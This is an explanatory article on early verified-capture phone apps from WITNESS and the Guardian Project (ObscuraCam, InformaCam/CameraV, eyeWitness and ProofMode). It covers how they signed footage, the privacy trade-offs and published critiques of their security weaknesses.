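# Sam Gregory, WITNESS and ProofMode: what early verified-capture apps taught about proving footage is real

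## WITNESS, the Guardian Project and footage that nobody can check

Verified capture means recording a photo or video with software that collects supporting data, such as the time and place, and signs the result at or just after capture. The signature lets anyone check later whether the file has been altered. Phone and camera makers now sell devices that do this, but some of the earliest working versions came from a partnership between the human rights organisation WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a collective of software developers. From 2011 they released phone apps for people who film abuses. ObscuraCam hid the people in a picture, InformaCam (later CameraV) added data to help prove where a picture came from, and ProofMode signed ordinary photos and videos in the background. Sam Gregory led the work at WITNESS and later brought its lessons to the industry's work on a common standard.

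### The two organisations and Sam Gregory

In 1991 a bystander with a camcorder filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, and news programmes around the world showed the tape. WITNESS grew out of that case, as Coda Story recounts in its introduction to an interview with Gregory, and WITNESS names the musician Peter Gabriel as a co-founder. The organisation started by getting cameras to activists, and later put more of its effort into training and into lobbying technology companies over how their products treat people who film under threat.

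The Guardian Project dates from 2009. According to Digital Rights Community's *Guardian Project*, Nathan Freitas started it after a company bought his employer and shelved security software that the staff had spent years writing. This convinced him that such tools should be open source, so that anyone could read the code and continue the work. WITNESS and the Guardian Project first worked together at a "hack day" during the 2010 Open Video Conference. WITNESS (2011) said it wanted to bring human rights values into how companies design cameras and video sites, and had decided to build some of the tools itself.

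Gregory joined WITNESS in 2000 and directed its programmes for most of the years when the apps were being developed. WITNESS announced on 4 April 2023 that he would become executive director, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Sam Gregory finally in the lead at Witness* (2023). He left that post on 28 August 2026, the date in WITNESS's notice of his departure, and in October WITNESS introduced Polly Fields, a long-serving board member, as interim director. Gregory is now a visiting scholar at American University and a board member of the Scott Trust, which owns *The Guardian*, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Gregory*. He has also written a good deal about his own projects. In his doctoral thesis, *From Social Media to Deepfakes* (2024), he acknowledges that he worked from a position of "privileged proximity and access" to the people and tools he was studying.

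### Why people doubt real footage

A phone video of a shooting often reaches a newsroom or an investigator at third or fourth hand. By then, someone has downloaded it and reposted it with a new caption, and the platforms it passed through have removed the metadata, which records details such as the time, location and device. The newsroom or investigator has only the footage and a stranger's claim about where it came from.

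In May 2012 the BBC illustrated a report on a massacre in the Syrian town of Houla with a photograph of body bags taken in Iraq in 2003. Mistakes like that make it easier for governments to dismiss accurate footage. After the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, Russian and Syrian officials said that rescuers had staged the scenes in the town's hospital. In 2023 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine. Gregory told Coda Story that WITNESS had begun to notice such disputes about ten years earlier, especially over Syria, where rival sides used footage of atrocities to support conflicting stories.

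The Syrian Archive, a project of the group Mnemonic, shows how much work it takes to settle such disputes when the camera recorded nothing to help verify the footage. Its researchers save a copy of each video and check it by hand. They look at what else the account has posted and, where they can, talk to the person behind it. They work out the location by matching minarets, ridgelines and rooftops in the frame with satellite images, and by listening for regional accents. They work out the date by comparing the upload time with other videos and reports of the same event. The method produces good evidence, but a trained person has to check every clip, and a video from a windowless cell may offer nothing to match.

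It also depends on copies that someone else controls. Gregory recalled that Mnemonic saw hundreds of thousands of videos of the Syrian conflict disappear overnight after YouTube changed its moderation algorithm.

### What a signature adds

Verified capture does part of this work during filming, when a phone can still record the time and place directly. Most phones already write some metadata into each photo, but on its own that is weak evidence because anyone can change it with free software. Verified-capture apps use cryptography to make such changes detectable.

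A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code, any change gives a different one, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct another file that matches. A digital signature ties that code to a person or device. The signer produces the signature with a secret private key, the only key that can produce it, and publishes a matching public key that anybody can use to check it.

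Suppose a woman films a policeman hitting a demonstrator. Her app computes a hash of the video and its metadata together, then signs the hash, which begins with 7c1e. Before the video reaches her lawyer, somebody cuts the first six seconds, in which the demonstrator throws a bottle. The lawyer's software computes the hash of the file that arrived and gets one beginning with b940. The signature was made for the original hash, so the check fails. Whoever made the cut can compute a new hash but cannot sign it as her without her private key. They could sign it with their own key, but a lawyer who already knows which key is hers would notice. A failed check does not prove bad faith, because a messaging app that compresses videos will also change the hash.

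Courts want to know who has held a piece of evidence, and whether anyone altered it, from its creation to its use. The record of this is called the chain of custody. For a physical object, it may be a form that every handler signs. For a digital file, people can note the hash, a code computed from the file's contents, at each handover. If the lawyer's copy and the court's copy have the same hash, nobody changed the file in between. An archive can vouch for a video only from the day it downloaded it, but signing the video at capture starts the record on the phone.

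A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the events were real, because someone could use a signing app to film actors staging a beating or a screen playing old film. The signature also does not cover a caption added later, and a signed timestamp is only as accurate as the phone's clock.

Gregory described to Coda Story a video that Myanmar's military government released in March 2021. In it, the former chief minister of Yangon, by then a prisoner, appeared to accuse Aung San Suu Kyi of corruption. He sat very still and his mouth seemed out of time with his voice. An online detector rated the clip 95% likely to be a deepfake, a fake video made with AI, and the result spread quickly. Gregory concluded that the footage was real and the confession most likely forced. A trustworthy signature from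 the camera could have settled whether the video was a deepfake, but not whether the prisoner spoke freely or told the truth. Gregory says such tools should offer "signals of trustworthiness, rather than absolute confirmation of truth".

### Being believed and staying hidden

The data that helps a friendly investigator will also help a hostile one. In an article in *The Fibreculture Journal*, Gregory (2015) imagines an activist who has just filmed a protest, or a victim's testimony, under a repressive government. The activist can upload the video at once and perhaps win public attention while it still matters. But the police can watch it too, so the activist should blur the faces and remove the metadata first. Or the activist can hold the video back for investigators and a possible trial, but then blurring a face or deleting a location destroys evidence the court will need. Many people want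 to use the same recording for both purposes, with phones and platforms that are "not built for either of your needs, let alone for both".

Gregory's evidence for the danger comes from Homs, early in the Syrian war. An activist who used the name Rafeeq wrote that government forces had arrested many of his friends for protesting, but at checkpoints around the city rather than at the protests. Special teams were searching the videos activists had posted online. When one friend denied under torture that he had joined a rally, the interrogator played him a clip that showed his face. WITNESS's *Visual Anonymity and YouTube's New Blurring Tool* (2012), which Gregory wrote, quotes more of Rafeeq's account, including the arrest of a man who had been filmed clearing rubble from a street. Rafeeq and his colleagues began filming from angles that showed the crackdown but not protesters' faces. The people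 filming were also at risk. RFE/RL reported that after unrest in western Kazakhstan, the authorities tried to find those who had filmed police firing live rounds at protesters.

Keeping two versions, an untouched original for investigators and a blurred copy for the public, solves some of this. But the original still has to be stored somewhere, at first on the phone, where the police can find it. In 2011, WITNESS described a human rights worker who records villagers' testimony and is caught by the police on the way back to his lodgings. A reader in Sudan replied that the authorities there searched the phones of the demonstrators they caught, and that his movement had lost a lot of footage that way.

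In the 2015 article, Gregory argued that people should control their metadata, using software that protects privacy by default and lets them add identifying data when they choose to. WITNESS called adding this data by choice "metadata for good". Gregory was writing two years after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance, when many people equated metadata with spying. He accepted that they had reasons, since poachers had used the location data in tourists' wildlife photos and stalkers had used such data to find women.

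The principle is reasonable, but an app can deliver only part of it. The article notes that mobile carriers and social networks collect their own metadata, and that people's choices are limited by the tools available and by how well they understand them. The article relies on Gregory's professional experience and does not measure how often either kind of harm occurs, but the Homs testimony is enough to show that the danger was real.

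### ObscuraCam and the YouTube blurring tool

The partners' first joint app, ObscuraCam, hid identifying details in photos. They released a test version for Android phones on 23 June 2011, after five months of development. *Announcing ObscuraCam v1*, the Guardian Project's launch post (Derek, 2011), describes how it worked. The user took a photo or picked an existing one, and on import the app deleted the file's metadata, including GPS position, camera model and time. It then marked any faces it detected, and the user could mark other areas by hand. The app pixelated the marked areas by default. Other options included a solid black box, blurring everything outside the marked area, and a pair of Groucho Marx glasses, which the developers recommended for defeating facial recognition. After previewing the result, the user could save it or send it to another app.

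This first release handled only still images, and it left some identifying traces in them. A reader commenting on WITNESS's earlier announcement of the project had warned that every camera leaves its own pattern of noise in its pictures, so police who seized a phone could take test shots and compare them with photos already online. Bryan Nunez of WITNESS promised to raise the issue with the team.

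ObscuraCam made a picture safer by removing the information that would help someone verify it. The partners knew this, and from the start they planned a companion app, InformaCam, to do the opposite. FLOSS Manuals' *More information on ObscuraCam* describes ObscuraCam as subtracting information and InformaCam as ensuring that accurate metadata accompanies the image.

An Android app from two small organisations would not reach most people who upload protest videos. WITNESS therefore also used ObscuraCam as a reference design, a working tool built partly to show larger companies, mainly YouTube, how to offer face blurring themselves. On 18 July 2012 YouTube introduced a button that blurred all the faces in a video. Gregory welcomed it the same day, noting that WITNESS had asked for such a step for years.

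WITNESS's share of the credit is harder to determine. WITNESS states that it approached YouTube about visual anonymity in 2011 and "worked to pioneer an initial version" of the tool. Gregory's thesis likewise lists YouTube's decision among the effects of his research. The MacArthur Foundation's *Blurred vid* credits WITNESS with helping to bring about a later version, but the foundation helped fund WITNESS.

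YouTube's own account supports part of this. *Face blurring*, Conway's launch announcement for the company, quotes a WITNESS report to point out that no video site or hardware maker yet let users blur faces. Two months earlier, Victoria Grand, YouTube's head of communications and policy, had said that the company was working on blurring in response to requests from the human rights community, as Dark Reading's *YouTube Adds Face Blurring For Privacy* reported. She also cited complaints from people shown in videos against their will. It seems fair to conclude that campaigning by human rights groups, including WITNESS, influenced YouTube. But Conway does not mention ObscuraCam, and the claim that the app itself shaped the product comes only from WITNESS and Gregory.

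ObscuraCam altered the picture on the phone, before anyone else had it, while YouTube blurred a video after the user had uploaded it. YouTube then offered to delete the original from its servers, but any copy on the phone stayed there. Conway warned that YouTube's software might miss some faces or frames. In February 2016, YouTube added a way to blur any object the user selected, even a moving one, which was closer to marking areas by hand in ObscuraCam (YouTube, 2016).

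By then WITNESS was also asking the platforms for the reverse feature. In the 2015 article, Gregory called for an "eyewitness" or "proof" mode, modeled on InformaCam, that would let people add metadata to a video so that journalists and courts could trust it.

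## InformaCam and CameraV: recording everything the phone could sense

InformaCam started as a plugin for ObscuraCam that kept the data ObscuraCam threw away and recorded much more. Harlo Holmes, the technical lead, announced it in *Introducing InformaCam*, posted on the Guardian Project's website on 20 January 2012. Holmes promised "iron-clad" images for use in court and named a third partner, the International Bar Association.

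In January 2013 the project won about $320,000 in the Knight News Challenge, a competition for ideas in news and information. MediaShift (2013) listed Gregory and Bryan Nunez at WITNESS and Nathan Freitas and Holmes at the Guardian Project as the project leads. Freitas, who posts as n8fr8, wrote in *InformaCam wins Knight News Challenge* (2013) that only about a third of the money would pay for writing and testing software. The rest would go to deployment, partnerships and publicity, so the partners evidently expected adoption to be harder than development.

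Sources give different release dates because they refer to different events. The Guardian Project's *The InformaCam Wiki* (2013) dates the first prototype to 20 September 2012 and the first public beta to November 2013, though Holmes later called the 2013 version an alpha. CameraV, the finished app built on the InformaCam system, came later. A release log kept by n8fr8 (2015) lists builds from May and July 2015, and WITNESS introduced the app to a wider public that December in Hargrave's *New Mobile App 'CameraV' Helps Documenters Create Verifiable Media* (2015). WITNESS (2017) gives 2013 as InformaCam's launch, referring to the start of the Knight-funded project.

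### One photo, step by step

The Guardian Project's user guide, *CameraV app and the InformaCam System*, begins with setup. A new user enters a name, which can be a pseudonym, and chooses a password that locks the app. The user then takes six "boring" photos of something plain, such as a blank wall or a table, so that little detail obscures the sensor's noise pattern. The app uses these photos to make a fingerprint of the sensor, which an investigator can later use to check whether a picture came from that phone. A reader had warned that the same noise pattern could expose ObscuraCam's users.

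The app also creates a pair of keys for OpenPGP, an open standard for signing and encrypting files. The guide gives conflicting accounts of how the keys relate to the fingerprint. According to one chapter, reprinted from WITNESS's blog, the app derives a key from the sensor noise, but according to the chapter on security, it signs with an ordinary private key made during setup. The second account makes more sense, because the noise is present in every picture the camera takes and so cannot be secret. The fingerprint is better understood as supporting evidence about the hardware.

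While the user filmed, InformaCam continuously logged the phone's movement, compass direction, light, air pressure and GPS position, along with the nearest mobile mast and any Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth devices in range. It kept a series of GPS readings, whereas an ordinary photo file holds one. Someone who wanted to pretend a video was filmed in another town would have to invent networks, masts and pressure readings to match, and an investigator could compare the pressure readings with weather records.

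The app stored all this in a format called J3M (pronounced "gem"), short for JSON Mobile Media Metadata. It is a plain text file of named values. The guide's sample comes from a photo taken with a Nexus 4 phone on the morning of 10 December 2013, and includes these fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| createdOnDevice | 694db2c3… | Short identifier of the user's public key |
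| hashes | 9230de4b… | Hash of the picture's pixels |
| gps_coords | -71.1253508, 42.3286856 | Longitude and latitude |
| lightMeterValue | 13 | Surrounding light, in lux |
| pressureHPAOrMBAR | 1007.3 | Air pressure |
| cellTowerId | 79211356 | Mobile mast in use |
| ssid | cloudcity5ghz | Name of a Wi-Fi network in range |
| iW_free_text | watch out for icy sidewalks and roads | Note typed by the user |

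The sample's sensor readings run from about six seconds before the recorded capture time to eight seconds after. The hash covers only the pixels, so the app could put the J3M data inside the image file without changing the hash.

The app then signs the whole J3M record with the user's private key. In the design that Holmes announced in 2012, saving a picture brought up a list of "trusted destinations", which could be organisations, newsrooms or friends whose public keys the user had. The app encrypted the full version so that only the chosen recipient could open it, then sent it over Tor, a network that hides a file's origin from the recipient by passing it through several computers. For activists who needed to stay hidden as well as be believed, the app also made a second copy to post on Facebook or YouTube, which left out the metadata and hid any faces the user had marked.

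The guide gives an example of what to do when the connection isn't good enough to upload a video. A woman is filming in a rural part of Kenya where phones can send texts but have no data service. InformaCam computes the hash of her video and texts it to the secure server. A week later she uploads the full file from her office, and the server checks it against the hash it received earlier. If they match, nobody changed the video during that week, including the woman herself and anyone who took her phone. The text also proves that the video existed by the day it arrived, though not that she filmed it that day. Texting the hash is less private, however, because the message goes through the phone company without the protection of Tor.

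CameraV called this step "notarizing". Users could also post the code on Twitter, where anyone could see the date.

Some of CameraV's protection depended on settings that a user might never open. The Guardian Project's page for the app stated that it encrypted every photo and video on the device. According to the guide, however, CameraV opened the phone's normal camera by default, which saved files unencrypted in the usual place. To get encrypted files, the user had to switch to the app's own, more basic camera in the settings. This difference between the advertised protection and the default was serious for someone carrying testimony through a checkpoint.

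### Surveillance data as evidence

Lonneke van der Velden, in *Forensic devices for activism* (2015), calls InformaCam a "forensic device". She uses "forensic" in its older, wider sense of presenting proof before a forum, which may be a court or the general public, and "device" to mean an arrangement of people, rules and technology that makes something work. Van der Velden argues that the metadata a phone records becomes evidence only if somebody decides what to keep and how to label it so that a court can use it. InformaCam's developers made those decisions before anyone had taken a picture. Police could use such data to track activists, and the developers' choices let activists use it against the police.

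The developers' first metadata scheme had four categories. "Data" held the sensor readings, and "genealogy" held the file's chain of custody. "Intent" recorded who made the picture and with whom they wanted to share it, and "consent" recorded whether the people in it had agreed to be filmed and how they wanted to appear. The last two reflect Gregory's earlier writing on the duties of a witness towards victims. Holmes came to the subject through the standard for photo metadata. In her master's thesis, which van der Velden quotes, she noticed that the standard usually describes a field in three lines or fewer, but gives the copyright field four times as much space. She reasoned that if the format could serve copyright law, it could also serve human rights law.

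Van der Velden also describes how phones running the app could detect one another by Bluetooth, so each recording could provide evidence that other witnesses were there. One possible user was the Georgia Legal Services Program in the United States, which helps migrant workers whose bosses deny that they turned up for work. Logs placing a worker's phone at the workplace could help to show that the worker had been there.

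The article, which draws on the designers' publications and on interviews with them, is persuasive about what they wanted. Van der Velden notes, however, that there was not yet any experience of people using the system in practice. It was also unclear what courts would ask for, since international tribunals had set no particular standard for electronic evidence. Gregory told van der Velden that he did not want InformaCam to lead courts to insist on extra metadata, because much valuable footage would never have it.

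The extra data also reduced the privacy of some people who never used the app. A phone that logs every Bluetooth device in range at a demonstration makes a partial list of who attended. The consent category covered people in the picture but not the owners of nearby phones. The sample that Holmes published in 2012 contained a full Bluetooth address and the phone's unique serial number. By the time of the guide, the app replaced Bluetooth addresses with hashes, which the makers described as an attempt to preserve "some privacy" for people in the area.

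Hashing was only a partial fix. The guide's sample still lists Wi-Fi networks by name and hardware address. The same address also always gives the same hash, so police who had seized a demonstrator's phone could in principle hash its address and search for the result in a file they had obtained. Van der Velden asked Holmes whether the project was becoming a form of surveillance. Holmes admitted the risk, but argued that many states could already collect such data and that giving it to citizens was a step towards "equality of arms".

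Holmes accepted, in an interview for Exposing the Invisible's *Harlo Holmes*, that anyone could modify InformaCam's public code, so a forger could write a version of the app that invented its readings and signed them correctly. Part of her answer was that an organisation collecting footage should meet its contributors, take their public keys in person and give less weight to a key emailed by a stranger. It could also check that a contributor had got the app from an official source.

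To check the phone itself, Holmes pointed to SafetyNet, a Google service that assessed whether a device was trustworthy. SafetyNet was an early form of device attestation, in which a platform owner vouches for an app or a phone. The team had not finished building its own version when the beta came out, and Google's needed an internet connection, which the woman in Kenya would not have had. Holmes still spoke of giving judges "irrefutable" data points, but her own account of the modified app suggests that the word is too strong.

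### The eyeWitness app in court

On 8 June 2015 the International Bar Association launched an app called eyeWitness to Atrocities, with support from the legal information company LexisNexis (RELX, *EyeWitness to Atrocities App launched*, 2015). Van der Velden calls it a spin-off, built on the open-source code from the work with the Guardian Project. The eyeWitness team has described its origins differently. TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* (2019) reports that the association began the project in 2011 and spent four years on research. The project's director, Wendy Betts, said the team "looked at existing tools" during that time. The article does not mention InformaCam.

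Both accounts could be true. The association was an InformaCam partner by January 2012, and van der Velden had corresponded with the developers and received comments from Gregory on a draft. So eyeWitness probably grew out of the partnership, but it is uncertain how much of InformaCam's code went into it.

InformaCam let users choose where to send their footage, and each organisation that wanted to receive it had to set up a secure repository. eyeWitness instead sends all footage first to a single server hosted by LexisNexis, where volunteer lawyers review and catalogue it for possible use by investigators.

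Footage from the eyeWitness app first helped in a trial for mass crimes in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In May 2012 a rebel militia attacked two villages in South Kivu and killed more than 40 people. Five years later, lawyers for the victims went to the villages and recorded evidence of mass graves. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* explains that WITNESS had trained the lawyers in filming for evidence and that they used the app there. A military tribunal in Bukavu watched an extract and, on 21 September 2018, gave two militia commanders life sentences. Justice Info's *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time* confirms that no Congolese court trying mass crimes had seen such evidence before.

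WITNESS and its partners presented the verdict as a success for video evidence. Justice Info was more careful in *Mass atrocities?*, noting that nobody could tell how much the footage had contributed because the full written judgment was not yet available. The video showed graves years after the killings and could not identify the killers. Betts herself told TRIAL International that video "cannot stand alone in a trial" and has to fit with testimony and other evidence.

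The International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage* describes four later, less dramatic cases in Kharkiv. Three sought compensation for damaged commercial property. In the fourth, a taxpayer challenged a tax decision because bombing had destroyed the office and its financial records. All four concern the war, but none is a war crimes prosecution. Even so, reliable evidence of time and place can matter a good deal in such disputes.

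By June 2025 users had captured more than 85,000 items, and the project had sent over 100 dossiers to bodies such as the United Nations and the International Criminal Court, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* (2025). The total reached 100,000 in October 2026, the association announced in *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities reaches 100,000 footage milestone*. The association has named very few court cases by comparison, though investigators may use footage years after it is recorded.

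### A tool to remember in a crisis

InformaCam struggled to reach regular use. The public beta the partners showed in 2013 could send material only to a test site, and the team warned that it was "not meant for actual reporting", according to Journalism.co.uk's *InformaCam app 'to help verify citizen media more securely'*. Freitas hoped that within six months he could name organisations that had adopted the tool. He acknowledged that encrypting a large high-definition video could take a while. WITNESS later tested CameraV in Rio de Janeiro with the video activists of Coletivo Papo Reto. WITNESS's *CameraV App Featured by Al Jazeera's Rebel Geeks Series* points to a documentary that shows the test.

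The makers explained the problem most clearly when they released CameraV's successor. In *Combating "Fake News" With a Smartphone "Proof Mode"* (2017), n8fr8 wrote that they were proud of the work but had ended up with a "complex application and novel data format". Any group that wanted to use it had to invest heavily in learning the app and finding a way to read J3M files. Worse, CameraV was an app that people had to "decide and remember to use, in a moment of crisis", and someone who sees a policeman raise a baton will open the camera they always use.

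The developers had already tried to deal with this inside CameraV by adding a background setting, called "Proof Mode", that attached sensor data to pictures from any camera app. But the user first had to unlock CameraV and turn the setting on, and the phone displayed a permanent notification while it was running. WITNESS agreed with the diagnosis in 2017, but noted that some communities still used CameraV and that many people valued its encrypted storage. By then users were reporting that the older apps no longer worked properly. The Guardian Project eventually marked CameraV as inactive and directed visitors to ProofMode, its much simpler replacement.

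Three years earlier, Gregory had argued that even a well-made specialist app would miss most of the people who needed it. He made this argument in *How An Eyewitness Mode Helps Activists (and Others) Be Trusted* (Gregory, 2014), written just before he led a session called "Metadata for Good?" at RightsCon, a digital rights conference. He wrote that a future bystander like George Holliday, who filmed the Rodney King beating, would not have a human rights app on his phone. If he did, the app might mark him out as an activist in a dangerous situation.

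Gregory concluded that the feature belonged in the cameras and platforms people already used, such as Android, YouTube and Facebook. People would choose an "eyewitness" or "proof" mode before they recorded or shared something. A camera in this mode would save rich metadata, perhaps in J3M, with a way to check that the file was intact. A platform could confirm that a video matched its hash, or tell viewers that the person who filmed it could supply more data. Gregory also proposed independent "notary" servers to record that certain pixels and sensor readings existed at a certain time, and an escrow service to hold the sensitive data for chosen recipients. Software would hide the cryptography, so that using the feature would be as easy as paying for a coffee by phone.

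He admitted that human rights alone would probably not persuade the companies, calling that case "a long-shot", so he added commercial arguments. Newsrooms could check viewers' footage faster, insurers could trust photos of a damaged car, and people trading with strangers online could show that their pictures were genuine. WITNESS and the Guardian Project were offering manufacturers and app developers their code and the J3M format, or encouraging them to build something similar.

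The argument about numbers is convincing, and CameraV's later history supports it. The argument about safety is weaker. If every phone has a proof mode, having one doesn't incriminate anyone, but a phone with the mode switched on and a gallery full of signed protest videos would still attract police attention. On privacy, Gregory wrote only that the idea would need "careful balancing".

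## ProofMode: signing ordinary photos and videos in the background

The Guardian Project released ProofMode for Android phones on 24 February 2017. People still had to install it themselves, but once they switched it on they could keep using their normal camera. This was as close as two small organisations could get to the "proof" mode that Gregory had asked phone makers to build in 2014.

Most of the design goals in n8fr8's launch post addressed problems with CameraV. CameraV took several steps to set up, while ProofMode created its own keys the first time it ran and needed no account or training. It showed no permanent notification, took up less than 3 MB, and had run for months on old, cheap phones before the release. It wrote its data as CSV, a plain table that any spreadsheet program can open, instead of CameraV's J3M format. It signed everything with OpenPGP because many human rights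 groups and newsrooms already knew how to check such signatures.

The app also left the original photo or video untouched and kept its data in a separate file, so a user could post a picture without posting that data. A button in Android's quick settings, next to those for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, turned the app on and off. WITNESS's *Why Proof?* presented ProofMode both as a tool for immediate use and as a reference design for phone makers and social media companies.

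### From the shutter to the recipient

The clearest account of how ProofMode worked comes from one of its harshest critics. Lieberbiber's technology blog post, *The Guardian Project's "Proof Mode" app for activists doesn't work*, follows a photo taken with a Sony phone on 7 March 2017. The phone finished saving the picture at 14:37:44. ProofMode checked the camera folder for new files every ten seconds. When it found this one, it computed a hash using SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, then wrote the hash and the phone's readings at that moment to a CSV file. It signed the picture at 14:37:55 and the CSV file a second later.

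The snapshot included the time, the phone's make, screen size and language, the type of network it was on, and its network address. With the user's permission, it could also include the phone's unique identifier and location. This was a much shorter list than CameraV's. ProofMode could sign a file and take most of the readings without an internet connection.

To send the proof, the user opened the picture in the phone's gallery, tapped "Share Proof" and chose one of three options. The fullest sent four files:

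| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| IMG_20170307_143742.jpg | The photo, as the camera saved it |
| IMG_20170307_143742.jpg.asc | The signature on the photo |
| IMG_20170307_143742.jpg.proof.csv | The hash and the phone's readings |
| IMG_20170307_143742.jpg.proof.csv.asc | The signature on the readings |

The user could also leave out the photo to make the message smaller, or choose "Notarize Only", which produced a few lines of text giving the file's name, the time it was last modified, its hash and the signing key's identifier. As with InformaCam, users could text this from a place with no data service, but they could now send it to anyone, through any messaging app.

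A recipient who has the sender's public key can use free software to check both signatures and detect any change to the photo or the table. The signed table contains the photo's hash, so nobody without the private key can attach the table to a different photo. WITNESS suggested comparing several pieces of data, such as the GPS position with the Wi-Fi network, or the key with the device's identifier.

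The recipient can't tell from any of this whether the readings were true when the phone recorded them, or whether the picture came from the phone's camera. The key doesn't identify the sender either, since every copy of the app gave its key the same placeholder name, "noone".

### Signing a picture the camera never took

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) called the app "a good step in the right direction" in *"Proof Mode" for your Smartphone Camera*. Many of his readers disagreed. Bogdan Kulynych wrote, "I can sign whatever sensor snapshot I want with whatever picture I want." Another commenter asked what would stop him from editing a photo, inventing plausible metadata and signing both with a key copied from his own phone.

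In an even simpler test, Lieberbiber connected the phone to a laptop and copied a joke picture about Chuck Norris into the camera folder. Within seconds ProofMode signed it and recorded the current time, although the picture was a screen capture made elsewhere days earlier. The app could not distinguish a new photo from any other image that appeared in the folder.

The private key was also poorly protected. Its password was "password", written into the app's public code. Anyone who had rooted the phone (removed the maker's restrictions) could copy the key, and so could police with forensic tools. A forger did not need the app, because ordinary OpenPGP software could make a key that looked just like one of ProofMode's. If anyone asked to see the phone, the forger could say the police had taken it.

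These weaknesses also endangered honest users. Police who seized an activist's phone could load it with fake pictures, share the proofs under the activist's key and then expose the fakes, which would discredit everything else the activist had sent. One of Schneier's readers also worried that someone with a hundred signed pictures could work out which ones came from the same camera. ProofMode made this easy because, although users didn't have to register a name, a single key signed everything until they reinstalled the app.

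Lieberbiber concluded that the problem could not be fixed on an ordinary smartphone, because the person who films also owns the phone, holds the key and vouches for the result. The blog's model of a reliable system was a police body camera, a sealed box that the wearer can only switch on and off. The conclusion seems right for a file from a stranger with nothing else to support it. But somebody else could still vouch for part of the record, and the developers tried to arrange that.

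### Google's signature and other fixes

Freitas replied first on the developers' mailing list. He said the team had always understood that people could fake a picture. ProofMode was meant to show that a file existed at a certain time and to save the data the phone had when it detected the file. Investigators would still have to check that data, as they do with any evidence.

At the end of the month, n8fr8 (2017) conceded in *Proofmode critiques and progress* that knowledgeable people could "fool it six ways from Sunday" and listed the changes under way. The most important was device attestation through SafetyNet, the Google service that Holmes had wanted for InformaCam. ProofMode sent each photo's hash to Google, whose servers returned a signed statement covering the hash, the time, the phone's state and the app's version. A forger working on a laptop could imitate a ProofMode key but could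 not produce Google's signature. Someone using a rooted phone or an altered copy of the app would also have trouble getting a clean statement.

SafetyNet would not have caught the Chuck Norris picture, though. The blogger had used the official app, and on an untampered phone Google's statement would have been accurate even though the picture was misleading. Freitas considered having the app stop, or at least record it, whenever someone connected a USB cable. But a person can also download an image straight to the phone and move it into the camera folder. The thorough solution was for the app to take the picture itself, as CameraV could. The developers rejected that in 2017 because ProofMode would no longer work in the background.

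They also planned to register hashes with outside timestamping services, including OpenTimestamps, which records them on the Bitcoin ledger. The ledger is public and very hard to rewrite, so nobody has to trust the photographer's clock or Google. Readers of the Linux news site LWN argued in *Comments on "ProofMode"* (2017) that this was the most valuable part of the scheme. If a hash becomes public minutes after an explosion, a forger has had very little time to make a convincing fake. One reader added that this would hold only until people could say "Siri, fake that picture". Image generators can now do roughly that in seconds, so an early timestamp is much weaker evidence than it was in 2017.

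The team promised to keep the private key in the Android Keystore, the system's protected storage for keys. This makes the key much harder to copy, but someone holding an unlocked phone could still use the app to sign photos and videos.

As their last argument, n8fr8 wrote that the developers had designed the app with activists who would share the data inside communities that already trusted one another. A lawyer who has worked with a photographer for years may know the photographer is honest, but she still needs to know when and where each of 400 pictures was taken and whether any of them changed on the way to her. The app was useful for this, even with its flaws. But the launch post had "Combating 'Fake News'" in its title, and WITNESS suggested that the app might help with misinformation on Facebook, where most viewers know nothing about the person who filmed. The critics were right that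 the app could not do that.

Google's help also came with conditions. The phone had to be online and, according to Google's SafetyNet documentation, have the right version of Google Play services, the company's software layer on Android. Each copy of an app could make at most five requests a minute, which someone photographing a police charge could easily exceed. Google also learned from every request which phone was using the service and when.

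Some of the people most worried about surveillance could not get a clean result. Lieberbiber had pointed out that activists may root their phones to get around censorship. WITNESS's 2019 study of the dilemmas of verified capture, *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, accepted that these tools cannot verify the integrity of a rooted phone, but argued that nobody should automatically dismiss its owner's footage. GrapheneOS, which makes a privacy-focused version of Android, says apps that require Google certification do not work on its system.

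Google then deprecated SafetyNet in 2022 and shut it down completely in January 2025, according to its *About the SafetyNet Attestation API deprecation*, so an app that still calls it gets only an error. Its replacement, Play Integrity, similarly checks for a genuine app on a certified device, but also checks whether the user got the app from Google Play, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. That last check is awkward for ProofMode, which the Guardian Project also distributes through its own repository for people who avoid Google's store. By default, an app may make 10,000 requests a day across all its users, though developers can ask for more. Any verified-capture app that relies on this kind of attestation has to follow Google's rules and rebuild part of its system when Google changes them.

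### Unencrypted proof on the phone

ProofMode's design goals called for strong cryptography for signing "but not encryption", and the app had no equivalent of CameraV's encrypted storage. It left the pictures in the normal gallery and the readings in plain files, so anyone who got into the phone could read a table of when, and often where, its owner had filmed.

Tella, another app for documenting human rights abuses, had the same problem. According to WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, Tella once collected extra metadata when people filmed with either the phone's default camera or the one inside the app. The metadata from the default camera stayed on the phone unencrypted, and Tella dropped that option. This gave users more privacy, but they had to remember to open the app before filming, the same requirement that had caused CameraV to fail.

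A background app suits someone who may unexpectedly witness a crime and whose phone the police are unlikely to search. Someone who expects a search is better off with encrypted storage, even if it means missing a few shots. With either design, the user still risks being caught with the app on their phone.

### A camera app again

ProofMode's later versions moved away from the 2017 design. The developers had hoped to have an iPhone version in testing within months, and Apple's App Store now lists the app as *Proofmode*. On Google Play it is called "Proofmode: Verifiable Camera". It has its own camera and, at about 27 MB, is more than nine times the size of the 2017 version, which was meant to be almost invisible. Because the app takes the picture itself, it can establish where the picture came from, which the folder-watching version could not do.

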